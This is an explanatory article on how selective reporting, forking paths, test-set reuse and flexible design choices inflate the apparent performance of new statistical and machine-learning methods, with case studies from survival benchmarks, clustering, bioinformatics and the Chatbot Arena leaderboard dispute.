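Researchers often have more choices to make in simulation studies. *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2023) lists what they commonly leave vague: the aim, the process that generates the data, the methods and their settings, the quantity to estimate, the performance measure, and what to do when a method fails to produce an answer. Since simulations are very easy to repeat, a researcher can try many combinations of these choices and then find a plausible justification for the one that gave the best results.

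### How large a lead luck can produce

The size of the illusion follows from a short formula. Write the observed lead of A in comparison *j* as

*D*ⱼ = *δ*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ,

where *δ*ⱼ is the true lead and *e*ⱼ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s* (the standard error). Assume that all the true leads are zero and that all *k* comparisons have the same standard error. If the errors are independent, the largest observed lead is on average

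E[max *D*ⱼ] = *s* · *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the average of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For *k* = 12, *m*ₖ is about 1.63. With a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the best of the 12 comparisons will therefore show a lead of about 0.8 points on average, although the two methods are equally good.

To allow for correlation, split each error into a part that all comparisons share and a part of its own:

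*e*ⱼ = *s*(√*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *U*ⱼ),

where *Z* and the *U*ⱼ are independent standard normal variables and *ρ* is the correlation between any two comparisons. The shared part raises or lowers all 12 leads together, so the researcher gains nothing from it by choosing. She can select only on the *U*ⱼ, which gives

E[max *D*ⱼ] = *s* · √(1 − *ρ*) · *m*ₖ.

With *ρ* = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the average lead of the best comparison is about 0.4 points.

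| Comparisons to choose from | Chance of at least one false alarm (independent) | Average best lead, independent | Average best lead, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.12 | 0.56 |

If she repeats the chosen comparison on fresh data, the expected lead is zero, because the new errors are independent of her choice.

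Selection exaggerates real advantages too. If A truly leads by 0.3 points in all 12 versions, the best of 12 independent comparisons will show a lead of about 1.1 points. Assuming equal standard errors also understates the exaggeration, because a comparison on the small datasets alone would probably be noisier than one on all 60, and the noisiest comparisons are the most likely to produce the largest lead.

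The same thing happens on public leaderboards even if everybody behaves well, because the top score is the best of many. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derived a version of this formula for models of equal ability and used resampling to estimate the inflation on 14 leaderboards for language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, two entries shared the lead with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of this. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

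They also checked the effect directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, finding the winner on one half, and scoring it again on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.4 points, and their correction reduced this to 0.7. The inflation is smaller on the full leaderboards, because halving the number of tasks makes it about 1.4 times as large. The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 on one with 50. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

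### Choosing the conditions instead of the noise

In a simulation study, a researcher can make the standard error as small as she wants by generating more datasets. This removes the illusion described above, unless she keeps checking the results and stops when she likes them. If she tests for a difference at the two-sided 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, she has about a 14% chance of finding a difference where there is none. Pawel and colleagues also warn against trying different seeds (the starting values for the random number generator) until a favoured method wins. Changing the seed can produce such a win when there are few repetitions.

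More repetitions don't help if she chooses which conditions to report after seeing the results. Suppose she simulates 20 conditions, ten in which only a few variables affect the outcome and ten in which many do. A beats B by one point in each of the first ten and loses by one point in each of the others, so the methods are equal on average. If she reports only the first ten, A appears to be one point better.

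Her average lead is the mean of the true leads in the reported conditions, plus an error. Adding repetitions shrinks the error but does not change the true leads. If the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 10 points between simulated datasets, the standard error is about 0.3 points with 100 datasets per condition and about 0.03 with 10,000. With the larger number, she would report a lead of 1.00 points, give or take 0.06. That figure is accurate for the ten conditions, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it to describe A and B in general.

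Another team that reran her code with new random numbers would find the same one-point lead. They would discover the problem only if they chose their own conditions or saw the ten she left out.

Pawel and colleagues describe how this happens in practice. A researcher changes the noise level, the number of variables or the strength of the effects until her method wins, then reports those settings as if she had planned them. They did this deliberately with a method they had made up, and made it look better than established competitors. They don't object to varying the conditions, which is a good way to learn how a method works. In the example above, a paper that reported all 20 conditions would be more useful than one that announced a winner, because readers would learn when to use A and when to use B.

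With real datasets, both kinds of selection usually happen together. If A wins on 35 of 60 datasets and the researcher finds a reason to keep mostly those, some of the wins will be due to luck and others to real features of the data that suit A. Retesting on new data of the same kind would remove only the wins due to luck.

### When the researcher runs only one analysis

The calculations so far assume that someone looks at several results and picks the best. Many researchers can truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is not a sufficient defence. They distinguish four procedures, writing *y* for the data, *T* for the test and *φ* for all the choices that go into it, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare:

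- *A single possible test*, *T*(*y*). There is nothing to choose.
- *A choice made in advance*, *T*(*y*; *φ*). The researcher fixes *φ* before seeing the data.
- *Forking paths*, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). She runs one test, but she would have run a different one if the data had been different.
- *Fishing*, *T*(*y*; *φ*ⱼ) for many *j*. She runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that forking paths are common but fishing is uncommon. When critics point out forking paths, researchers take this as an accusation of fishing and deny it, usually sincerely. But to defend their p-values, they would have to show that they had made their choices in advance.

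Two 2013 papers in the same psychology journal used different days of the menstrual cycle to study the effects of fertility. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported that fertility had opposite effects on the political views of single and married women. Each choice was reasonable, but other choices would have been too. If Beall and Tracy had found a pattern only for pink, or only among the older women in their sample, it would have fitted their theory just as well.

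The same thing can happen in a benchmark study. Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B on 30 small and 30 large datasets. She sees that A looks better on the large ones and remembers that A is a flexible method that needs a lot of data, so she tests only the large datasets. If A had looked better on the small ones, she would have remembered that A has built-in protection against overfitting and tested those instead. She therefore gets a significant result whenever the better-looking half would give one. If the methods are really equal, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%, about twice the 5% she assumes, even though she ran only one test. The risk would be higher still if she could also have divided the datasets by number of classes or share of missing values, but nobody could say exactly how high.

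Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, because it is a statement about data that nobody observed. A study can therefore be criticised for analyses that nobody ran, though they admit that this sounds paradoxical. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, adds that decisions about cleaning and preparing the data matter as much as the choice of test.

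A researcher could also reply that the analysis depended on the data because a paper should report what was found, not only what was expected. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this answer, provided she gives up the p-value, since she can no longer claim that such a result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The observed lead is still evidence, which readers can weigh against what they knew before. If most earlier attempts to improve on B had failed, a lead of half a point should not do much to persuade them that this one succeeded.

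Forking paths matter less when the real differences are large and the measurements precise. A method that makes half as many errors as its rivals will win on nearly every path the researcher could have taken. But in the leaderboard data from Xu and colleagues, the median improvement in the top score was 0.8 points, about the same as the best of 12 independent comparisons in the example with no real difference.

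### Testing a method after tuning it

Suppose a developer tries 20 variants of a method on some datasets, then uses the same datasets to test the best one against an existing method. If none of the variants is really better than the existing method and the errors are independent, the best variant has a 64% chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05 and an 18% chance of reaching p ≤ 0.01. The p-value is calculated as if the developer had tried only the winning variant, so a p-value of 0.01 no longer means that such a result would occur by chance only 1% of the time.

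If she had written down all 20 variants at the start, she could correct for them by testing each at the 0.25% level. Usually she has no such list, because what she tries third depends on how the first two did. Such choices, which statisticians call adaptive, are harder to correct for. In a 1983 simulation, David Freedman kept the variables that showed a significant relationship with an outcome, then ran a regression on them using the same data. The regression showed significant relationships although none existed.

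Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied how choices made after seeing results affect test sets. A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy if nobody used it to build or choose the model. Each score a researcher sees contains a little information about the chance quirks of that test set. When she uses the score to decide what to try next, her next model begins to depend on those quirks.

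To demonstrate this, they generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so that no classifier could do better than 50%. Their imaginary analyst kept the attributes that had some correlation with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined up to 500 of them into a simple vote. With 500 attributes, this classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on the test set but only 50% on new data.

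A rough calculation reproduces the effect. An attribute passed if its correlation with the label was at least one standard error (0.01) from zero in both sets, which about 500 of the 10,000 would do by chance. Those that passed had an average correlation of about 0.015 in the test set. That is too small to notice in one attribute, but across 500 it adds up to a signal of about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4. The signal is therefore 0.34 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable with that mean is positive 63% of the time.

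Dwork and colleagues also proposed Thresholdout, a way to reuse a test set safely. The analyst, who never sees the test set, submits a model, and the program compares its accuracy on the training and test sets. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so she learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added and uses up part of a limited budget. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. When the researchers made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

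How much damage ordinary reuse of a test set can do depends on how people use the feedback. In their summary of the theory, Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) explain that the test set needed to score all of *k* models to a given accuracy grows in proportion to log *k* if the models are fixed in advance, but can grow as fast as √*k* if each model can depend on earlier scores. Going from a thousand models to a million doubles the required size in the first case and can multiply it by about 32 in the second.

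The √*k* requirement is a worst case, in which someone extracts as much information as possible from the scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested in 2015 that the requirement might be smaller in practice. If researchers react only to clear improvements on the best score so far, they learn almost nothing about the test set from most submissions, and the requirement stays near log *k*. Their "Ladder" leaderboard enforces this by updating the best score only after a sufficiently large improvement.

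Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has many criteria. A model may be best under one weighting of the criteria and not under another, so many more submissions count as improvements. They proved that a number of criteria proportional to log *k* is enough to bring back the √*k* requirement. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions that switched at random between two existing models. In one setup, the leaderboard revealed a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The attacker then finished first on the test set but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

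These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi don't determine how often the problem arises in normal development. They add that the reassuring experience with single-score leaderboards may not apply to benchmarks with many criteria.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A public dispute in 2025 concerned how much a company can gain by testing many variants of a model and publishing the score of only one. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4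 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues proved that the best of several noisy scores is biased upwards, as in the formula above. To estimate the size of the bias, they simulated a company choosing among 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still gives a larger figure, 100 points for 10 variants.) They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

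LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that every company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of noise.

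The operators' objection to the simulation is stronger. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, they argue that it confused gains from luck with gains from choosing a better variant of a model. Only the gain from luck is a bias, they say, because helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. When they simulated identical variants using real Arena data, the top-scoring of 50 gained about 11 points by luck alone after 3,000 votes each.

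Both sides' figures depend on how many votes a variant has received. For 50 identical variants, *m*ₖ is about 2.25, so the operators' figure of an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points. But the scores in Cohere's experiment had margins of about ±20, which suggests a standard error of about 10 if these were 95% intervals. The best of 50 identical variants would then gain about 22 points, which is twice the operators' figure but still well short of 50 or 100.

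The operators also stressed that the bias fades because the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. This follows from the formula, since the expected error on new votes is zero. But if the published score pools old and new votes, the bias fades gradually, and halving it takes about as many new votes as old ones.

Fresh votes would not correct for a company adapting its models to the kind of question Arena users ask, because the new votes would be on the same kind of question. Singh and colleagues tested how large this effect could be by training a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that a language model, not human voters,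 had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result did not show what would happen on the Arena itself. That objection fairly limits what the experiment shows about the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of question without improving on another.

LMArena had first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this skipped the main point, which was that a company could submit dozens of models and choose which to release by their scores. Arena's current leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test multiple variants. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes after release. Only the company that made the unreleased variants receives their results, so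 outsiders who wanted to correct a preliminary score for selection would not know how many variants the released model had beaten.

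## How far can design choices change which method wins?

Several teams have each redone one study under different design choices to see how much freedom an ordinary benchmark leaves and how far the ranking of methods moves when someone uses that freedom. We can't get either from the arithmetic of selection, which only lets us calculate how large a lead luck can produce when a researcher has many comparisons to choose from.

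### One benchmark, 288 rankings

*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients will survive. It used 18 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Each dataset covered one type of cancer and had between 35 and 735 patients. Each patient had 5 to 11 clinical variables, such as age and tumour stage, and at least 90,000 molecular measurements of several kinds (hence "multi-omics").

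Eleven of the methods could use all of this information. The other two were reference points. "Clinical only" was an ordinary regression model that did not use the molecular data. The Kaplan–Meier estimate used no predictors, so it gave all patients the same survival curve.

The researchers repeatedly fitted each method to four-fifths of the patients in a dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth. They used two measures. The C-index measures how well a method orders patients by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The integrated Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted chance of survival and what happened, averaged over time. Lower is better, and random prediction gives 0.25.

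Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took these results and varied four decisions about how to turn them into a ranking. Two of them had worked on the original benchmark, and they did not set out to discredit it. The four decisions were:

- *Which datasets to include* (9 options): all 18, or only those below the median, or only those at or above it, in the number of clinical variables, patients, deaths or variables overall.
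- *Which measure to use* (2 options): the C-index or the Brier score.
- *What to do about failed runs* (4 options), in which a method crashed or never settled on an answer.
- *How to combine the datasets* (4 options): a method's mean score, its median score, its mean rank, or the number of datasets on which it did best.

That gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, and it would be possible to defend any of them in a paper. The rules for failed runs are the least familiar. Suppose a method has an average Brier score of 0.170 in the runs that worked. Each failed run then gets one of these scores:

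| Rule | If 10% of runs fail | If 30% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the successful runs | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Score of a random prediction | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Average up to 20% failures, random prediction above that (the original rule) | 0.170 | 0.250 |
| Weighted mixture of the two | 0.178 | 0.194 |

The first rule has the same effect as leaving out the failed runs. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for shared simulation studies, warns that if a method fails mainly on the hardest datasets, leaving out its failures can bias the comparison in its favour.

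Nießl and colleagues found that almost any of the 13 methods could rank almost anywhere. Eight came first in at least one of the 288 rankings, and four more came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, came third at least once, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one ranking.

The original averages show how the choice of performance measure can change a method's rank. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is last on the C-index, as it must be if the other methods do better than guessing, but it is in the middle of the table on the Brier score. CoxBoost, which builds a regression model in small steps, is tenth on the C-index and among the best four on the Brier score.

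Some results were fairly stable across the combinations. The clinical-only model came first or second in about half of them, compared with about 15% if all 13 methods had been interchangeable. It was also one of only three methods that never came last or tied for last. The others were block forest, a random forest that takes account of the different kinds of data, and a version of CoxBoost that gives priority to the clinical variables. All three had some way to keep the few clinical variables from being overlooked among the molecular ones. No single method won consistently across the 288 rankings, but it is reasonable to conclude from them that protecting the clinical variables in this way helps.

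### Changing one thing at a time

Because hardly anyone would compute 288 rankings and publish the most convenient one, Nießl and colleagues also imitated a researcher who favours one method and makes one change at a time. They started from the original settings, tried the four rules for failed runs, and kept the one that gave the favoured method its best rank. They then did the same with the four ways of combining datasets, the two measures and the nine selections of data, in that order. They left the measures and datasets until last because a researcher may feel uneasy about changing them and might do so only if the smaller changes had not helped.

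Such a search covers at most 16 of the 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods still reached their best rank across all 288, and three more came within one place of theirs. Eleven methods needed at most two changes to get there.

The outcome depended on where the search began. The favoured methods ended up with worse ranks when the search started from the C-index instead of the Brier score. When it started with the datasets, many methods needed no further change.

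### Which choices mattered most

To compare the four decisions, Nießl and colleagues used multidimensional unfolding, which plots rankings and methods as points on a map. Each ranking lies close to the methods it puts near the top, so similar rankings lie close together. The researchers could see how far a ranking moved when they changed one decision and kept the other three the same.

Changing the performance measure usually changed the ranking of methods substantially. The rankings formed two separate clusters, one for each measure. The C-index cluster was tighter, so the other decisions mattered less once a researcher had chosen the C-index. The choice of datasets also had a large effect. Datasets with small and large values of a characteristic shifted the ranking in opposite directions, and using all 18 datasets gave a ranking in between. How the datasets were combined tended to matter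 less, although the largest single change came from using the median instead of the mean. The rule for handling failed runs tended to matter least.

Splitting the datasets at the median is a mild form of selection. When Nießl and colleagues drew random groups of 1 to 17 datasets, the rankings varied more as the groups got smaller. Many evaluations, including most of those Liao and colleagues surveyed, use only a few datasets.

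The order of importance is different in anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual cases such as fraudulent payments. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, studied seven methods using a collection of 690 datasets. The choice of datasets and the methods' own settings affected the ranking most, while the performance measure had only a small effect. One likely reason is that both of their measures assess how well a method ranks unusual cases above normal ones. The C-index and the Brier score have less in common, because the Brier score also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are right. Nießl and colleagues did not vary the methods' own settings, so their 288 rankings leave out what may be a large source of variation.

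Klüttermann and colleagues found that five of the seven methods each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 benchmark settings. They recommend at least 200 datasets for a reasonably stable ranking, which is more than many fields have and about 11 times as many as the survival benchmark used.

### Unstable ranks and small differences

A ranking can change completely even when the scores barely change. In the original survival benchmark, 11 of the 13 methods had average Brier scores between 0.174 and 0.182. The 95% confidence interval for each average extended about 0.02 in either direction, more than twice the width of that range. These intervals mostly reflect differences between cancers, which affect all the methods, so a paired comparison is more precise. Herrmann and colleagues made paired comparisons between block forest, which had the best averages, and the clinical-only model. The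 p-values were 0.86 for the C-index and 0.78 for the Brier score, so there was no sign of a real difference.

They therefore wrote that block forest only slightly outperformed the clinical model, and advised caution about declaring any method superior. That conclusion holds up well under the reanalysis, but a claim that block forest was the best method, based on the same table, would not have.

Nießl and colleagues say that the small differences may be one reason the ranks were so unstable, and that their figures cannot be generalised to other benchmarks. They think the results of an analysis based on statistical tests might vary much less, though a researcher would also have several tests to choose from.

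Some of the variation in which method wins reflects real differences between the methods. A hospital deciding which patients to treat first needs a good ordering, which the C-index measures. A doctor telling a patient her chance of living five more years needs an accurate probability, so the Brier score is more relevant. One method may be better for the first purpose and another for the second. A researcher introduces bias when she chooses the question after seeing which one her favourite method answers best.

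### Making a useless method win

The survival methods were all serious proposals, so each arguably deserved to win under some conditions. Pawel and colleagues ruled out this explanation by testing a method they had made up and did not expect to have any advantage.

They called it the adaptive importance elastic net, or AINET. An elastic net is a regression model with a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps it from fitting noise. AINET first runs a random forest to see which variables are important, and then penalises those variables less. The weight on the penalty for variable *j* is

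*w*ⱼ = 1 − *I*ⱼ / (*I*₁ + … + *I*ₚ),

where *I*ⱼ is the variable's importance and *p* is the number of variables. This sounds sensible, but the average weight is always 1 − 1/*p*. With 50 variables that is 0.98, so unless a few variables dominate, AINET penalises nearly everything about as heavily as an ordinary elastic net does.

Pawel and colleagues registered a protocol before the main simulation. It specified 128 scenarios, which differed in the number of patients (100 to 5,000), how common the outcome was (1% to 10%), how strongly the variables were correlated, and the number of events per variable (patients with the outcome divided by the number of variables). Regression becomes unreliable when there are few events per variable. The competing methods were logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, an existing method that also varies the penalty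 between variables. The main measure was the Brier score.

They also justified the number of repetitions. They wanted the random error of the average Brier score to be no more than 0.0001. A trial run had given a worst-case variance of 0.2 for a single prediction, and each repetition had 10,000 test cases, so they needed

0.2 / (10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 repetitions.

AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net, and did not improve on logistic regression either. In the conditions that Pawel and colleagues chose as representative, the only rival it beat throughout was the adaptive elastic net. They then set about improving the story in three steps:

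1. *They changed the artificial data.* They let only a few variables affect the outcome and added a non-linear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable.
2. *They removed the elastic net.* AINET was still hardly better than its closest relative, if at all. They could justify the omission by saying that the comparison already had one less flexible method, one more flexible method and one of similar flexibility. The last of these was the adaptive elastic net, which AINET had beaten from the start.
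3. *They reported only the conditions with few events per variable.* Journals ask authors to be concise, and the paper could present AINET as a method designed for data with many variables and few patients.

By the end, AINET looked better than three established methods. The researchers had not falsified any result, and with 2,000 repetitions, chance had little effect on the outcome.

### What a reviewer could notice

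Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable research practices in simulation studies. Seven concern the design, eight the execution and five the reporting. They point out that a reviewer can ask for a missing rival but cannot know whether the researchers switched to another performance measure. Applying the same reasoning to the rest of the list gives roughly the following picture:

| Practice | Can a reviewer detect it from the paper? |
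|---|---|
| Giving no reason for the number of repetitions | Yes |
| Not reporting the random error of the results | Yes |
| Not sharing code, or describing the study too briefly to repeat | Yes |
| Adding or removing rivals to get the desired result | A reviewer who knows the field can spot a missing rival, but not why it is missing |
| Tuning the favoured method more carefully than its rivals | Only if the paper reports how the researchers tuned each method |
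| Reporting only favourable conditions | Sometimes, if the range looks oddly narrow |
| Starting with a vague aim, data-generating process or measure | No, because the finished paper can state all of them precisely |
| Changing any of these to get the desired result | No |
| Changing the rule for failed runs | No |
| Adding repetitions, or trying new random seeds, until the favourite wins | No, though rerunning the code with other seeds may expose it |
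| Justifying late decisions as if they had been planned | No |

The practices that a reviewer can see are mostly omissions, which authors can fix without changing the conclusion. The changes that made AINET look good are mostly in the lower half of the table. A reviewer can detect those only by comparing the paper with a dated protocol, and even that does not help if the researchers ran the simulation before registering it.

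In this case, though, AINET is a modified elastic net, so an alert reviewer could have asked for the obvious comparison between the two. Under the altered conditions, that comparison would have shown a small improvement or none. The reviewer would not have learned that the researchers had changed the data-generating process, but the paper would have lost most of its appeal.

A protocol does not guarantee good choices. The AINET protocol excluded runs in which a method failed to converge, a practice that *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* warns about. Pawel and colleagues fixed this rule in advance and committed to reporting how often each method failed, so they could not use the rule to help AINET. It could still have favoured whichever method failed most often.

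### Searching for favourable data

*Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms* (Ullmann, Beer and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with a real method, the clustering algorithm Rock. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without being given the correct groups. Rock moves each data point step by step towards the average of its neighbours, then groups the points that end up close together. Beer had helped to invent Rock, and its first publication had presented it as promising. Later studies showed that it was not generally better than competing methods.

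The team let an optimisation program play the part of the researcher. It tried 100 versions of an artificial dataset one after another, using the earlier results to decide what to try next. Its goal was to find the version with the largest value of

average of [score of Rock − score of the best rival],

taken over ten random datasets of that version. The score was the adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if an algorithm finds exactly the true groups and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The four rivals were well-known algorithms: k-means, DBSCAN, Mean Shift and spectral clustering. The program searched three kinds of data that researchers often use to test clustering, and found these versions:

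| Kind of data | Best version for Rock | Rock's score | Lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons (two crescents) | 1,000 points, noise level 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Blobs (round clouds) | 300 points, 3 dimensions, 2 groups | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Rings (one circle inside another) | 1,600 points, noise level 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Rock has the best score in all three rows. Its score on the rings is poor, and it wins there only because the other methods fail completely. A researcher with limited space might leave out that row and report only the other two, which would make a respectable results table.

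Rock's leads shrank or disappeared at nearby settings. On the crescents, DBSCAN did at least as well as Rock at every noise level tested below 0.15, and at 0.25 and above Rock was only slightly ahead of the other three rivals. On the clouds, Rock no longer beat k-means or spectral clustering once the data had more than five dimensions. At a noise level of 0.05 on the crescents, DBSCAN was better on average, but Rock matched it on some of the 100 random datasets. Someone who generated only one dataset could have got one of those by chance.

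Tuning DBSCAN made the largest difference. With standard settings, it scored 0.0007 on the chosen version of the crescents, no better than chance. After the team tuned its two settings, it scored 0.83. Rock stayed at 0.79 after tuning because the search had already picked data that suited its standard setting. Ullmann and colleagues conclude that DBSCAN outperforms Rock here. That is a little too strong, since Rock's scores varied so much between the ten datasets that its average has a standard error of about 0.05. But Rock clearly no longer has its lead of 0.36.

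Neither tuned score is a good guide for users, because the team tuned both algorithms by comparing their output with the true groups. Researchers often do this when they introduce a clustering method, but users can't, because they don't know the true groups.

### Eleven versions of one classifier

The earliest of these demonstrations also includes the clearest check on how much of an apparent success is real. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) tested an idea for predicting a patient's disease status or outcome from the activity of thousands of genes. They started with linear discriminant analysis, an old method that separates classes using the averages of the variables and the correlations between them. Correlations are hard to estimate when there are more genes than patients, so they used a database that groups genes that work together, and assumed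 that genes in the same group would be correlated. This did not reduce the error rate.

They then reported the results they could have published anyway. They had four datasets and 12 ways of preselecting genes (three statistical criteria, each keeping 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 genes). During development they had also thought of ten variants of the method, most differing in how they handled genes that belonged to no group or to several. For each dataset, they picked the way of preselecting genes that gave the original version its lowest error, and then picked the best of the 11 versions.

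As a check, they took the combination that had won on each dataset and applied it to the other three. The last column averages the error rates of the three combinations chosen elsewhere:

| Dataset | Patients | Error of the combination chosen on this dataset | Average error of the combinations chosen on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (leukaemia) | 72 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| CLL (leukaemia) | 22 | 12.9% | 22.5% |
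| Wang (breast cancer) | 286 | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| Singh (prostate cancer) | 102 | 7.8% | 13.6% |

The error rate rose in all four cases, and by far the most in the dataset with only 22 patients, where each patient accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The increase may not be due entirely to luck, because a version may suit one kind of data better than another. Whatever the cause, a user with new data should not expect the figure in the third column.

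The results on the small dataset would also have been the most tempting to publish. There, the optimised method beat support vector machines, a standard classifier, by 27 percentage points, but it beat the same discriminant analysis without the gene groups by only 1.7 points. That simpler method had an error of 14.6% on this dataset, whereas the three combinations chosen on other datasets had errors between 18% and 27%. This comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because its way of selecting genes was chosen on this dataset. The researchers could therefore have reported a large improvement, a slight one or a worse result, depending on which method they compared theirs with and which dataset they used to develop it.

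In the breast-cancer data, the version with the single lowest error was the best of the 11 in only three of the 12 ways of selecting genes, and another version was best in the other nine. A researcher looking for the lowest error would have published the less reliable of the two.

Jelizarow and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the method. In all four datasets, genes from the same group were not noticeably more correlated than other genes. This check explains why the idea failed better than any of the error rates do, and the researchers could have done it before building a classifier.

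### From possible to common

These examples show that design choices can change which method wins, but not how often they do, because the researchers picked the examples to make a point. Pawel and colleagues deliberately built a useless method. Jelizarow and colleagues used an idea that had already disappointed them, and Ullmann and colleagues used an algorithm that had already lost its early promise. The survival benchmark happened to have very close scores. A benchmark whose ranking hardly changed in 288 analyses would have been less interesting to publish, so published demonstrations may exaggerate how fragile benchmarks usually are.

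These results also don't show that researchers behave like the optimisation program. Ullmann and colleagues suspect that many papers on new clustering algorithms have the same problem, but they say explicitly that they do not try to estimate the size of the bias in the literature. They also decline to name suspect papers, because a reader usually can't tell whether a choice was made because it favoured the new algorithm.

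In these demonstrations, design choices could not make every method win. In the anomaly-detection study, one of the seven methods never came first in 1,016 settings, and another did so only once. The Kaplan–Meier estimate never ranked above third, and AINET could not clearly beat the elastic net even on data altered to suit it. First place in a flexible benchmark is therefore some evidence that a method is not among the weakest, but poor evidence that it is the best. Finding out how often published methods win because of such choices requires comparing the original claims with the results that other researchers get later.

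## Do claims for new methods hold up when others test them?

For *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) collected pairs of methods that had been compared first in a paper by the inventor of one of them and later in papers by people who invented neither. The methods clean up raw data from a chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical marking on genes, at about 450,000 places in the genome.

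Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats an older method, A. A later paper introduces method C and compares it with both. The inventors of C want C to win, but they have no obvious reason to care whether B beats A, so Buchka and colleagues treated the later comparison of A with B as neutral. In 27 relevant papers, they found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and neutrally in a later one.

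The newer methods ranked above the older ones in 18 of the 19 pairs (94.7%) in the papers that introduced them, but in 49.5 of 77 comparisons (64.3%) in later papers, with a tie counting as half. The gap was smaller when the researchers counted each experiment within a paper separately. The newer method then ranked higher in 83.2% of 164 experiments in the introducing papers and 61.2% of 667 in the later ones.

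General progress cannot explain the gap, because both figures compare newer methods with older ones. But it probably explains why the later figure is above 50%. The newer methods were better on average, though less reliably than their inventors' papers suggested.

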